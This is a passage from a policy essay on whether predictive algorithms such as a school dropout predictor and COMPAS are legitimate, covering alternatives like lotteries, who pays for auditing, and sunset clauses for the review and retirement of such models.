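They looked for these flaws in eight systems, including COMPAS and a student dropout tool called Navigate, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. Much of the evidence about Navigate was circumstantial. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate until the developer and the deployer show otherwise, whereas at present critics usually have to prove harm.

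Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a score for accident risk. Rich neighbourhoods score better, so families move there to get licences, and rejected teenagers can't find out what they did wrong. Most people would reject this scheme, and Wang and colleagues think people accept similar ones elsewhere only out of habit.

The main reply is that without the model, a person decides unaided. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often than others. If counsellors would give the 500 places to pupils they happen to know, banning the model might make the selection less fair.

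But unaided judgment is rarely the only alternative. Wang and colleagues suggest fixed categories, like those used to decide who got the first COVID-19 vaccines, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Both sides therefore need a comparison between the system and the best simple method available, but they disagree about who should have to produce it.

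The Wisconsin case supports the first flaw on their list, since accurate predictions brought no clear gain, but it counts against the fourth, since dropping out proved fairly predictable. Ranking whole schools would fall outside their definition because it involves no decision about an individual.

The presumption seems right for systems that impose burdens, such as jail or a fraud investigation, on people who can't go elsewhere. It is less convincing for an offer of tutoring. Wang and colleagues allow for this by holding systems that impose burdens to a higher standard than systems that offer opportunities, but the flag that gets a pupil tutoring can become a burden if teachers start to expect less of that pupil. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction stigmatises pupils and reproduces injustice however accurate it is. Someone who believes this will reject every version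 of the predictor, no matter how well it is tested.

Someone must also decide whether the presumption has been overcome. Green proposes that an agency publish a written case for an algorithm, including evidence that any human review works, and wait for public approval before using it. For the district, that approval could be a school board vote after a hearing. A majority can still approve something that hurts a minority, so the vote can't replace discrimination law.

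### Who pays

If testing, monitoring and appeals cost the district $60,000 a year, that would be 6% of the $1 million it spends on support, or enough to pay for 30 places. A small district with 500 eighth-graders might have 25 places, costing $50,000 in all. Much of the testing would cost the small district as much as it costs the large one, so the small district would spend more on governing the model than on helping pupils.

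The small district would do better to use the attendance rule or rely on a state office that tests the model once on pooled records from similar districts. The vendor could pay for the basic tests, but an auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to please it. Lam and colleagues list possible safeguards, including banning auditors from selling their clients other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and letting the government choose the auditor.

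### Review dates and sunset clauses

A review date only requires someone to look at the model again, while a sunset clause ends permission to use the model unless someone renews that permission.

The United States has had mixed results with sunset clauses. Colorado passed the first state sunset law for public agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states soon copied it. Several later dropped or suspended theirs because the reviews were laborious and closed few agencies. Congress set some surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then kept renewing them until they lapsed in 2020. Renewal can easily become routine, so a sunset clause should also specify what evidence is required for renewal.

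The date has to fit the evidence. If the predictor starts in autumn 2027, its first pupils will graduate in 2032, and the district will have lottery results for three years' pupils by the summer of 2034. A two-year clause would force a decision before anyone knew whether the programme worked. The district could instead review the early signs every two years and let permission expire at the end of 2034. It should retire the model sooner if

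- the simpler rule reaches as many future dropouts for the same money
- the model breaches a monitoring limit and nobody fixes the cause within a term
- the owner's post falls vacant and nobody takes it over
- the support programme loses its funding, since a flag without help is only a label.

If the lottery shows that the programme itself doesn't work, the district should change the programme before it buys a better model.

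Over seven years, a school system can lose the knowledge of how it worked before the model. The district can guard against this by also applying the attendance rule every autumn, which takes little effort and gives staff a list they can use as soon as the model stops.
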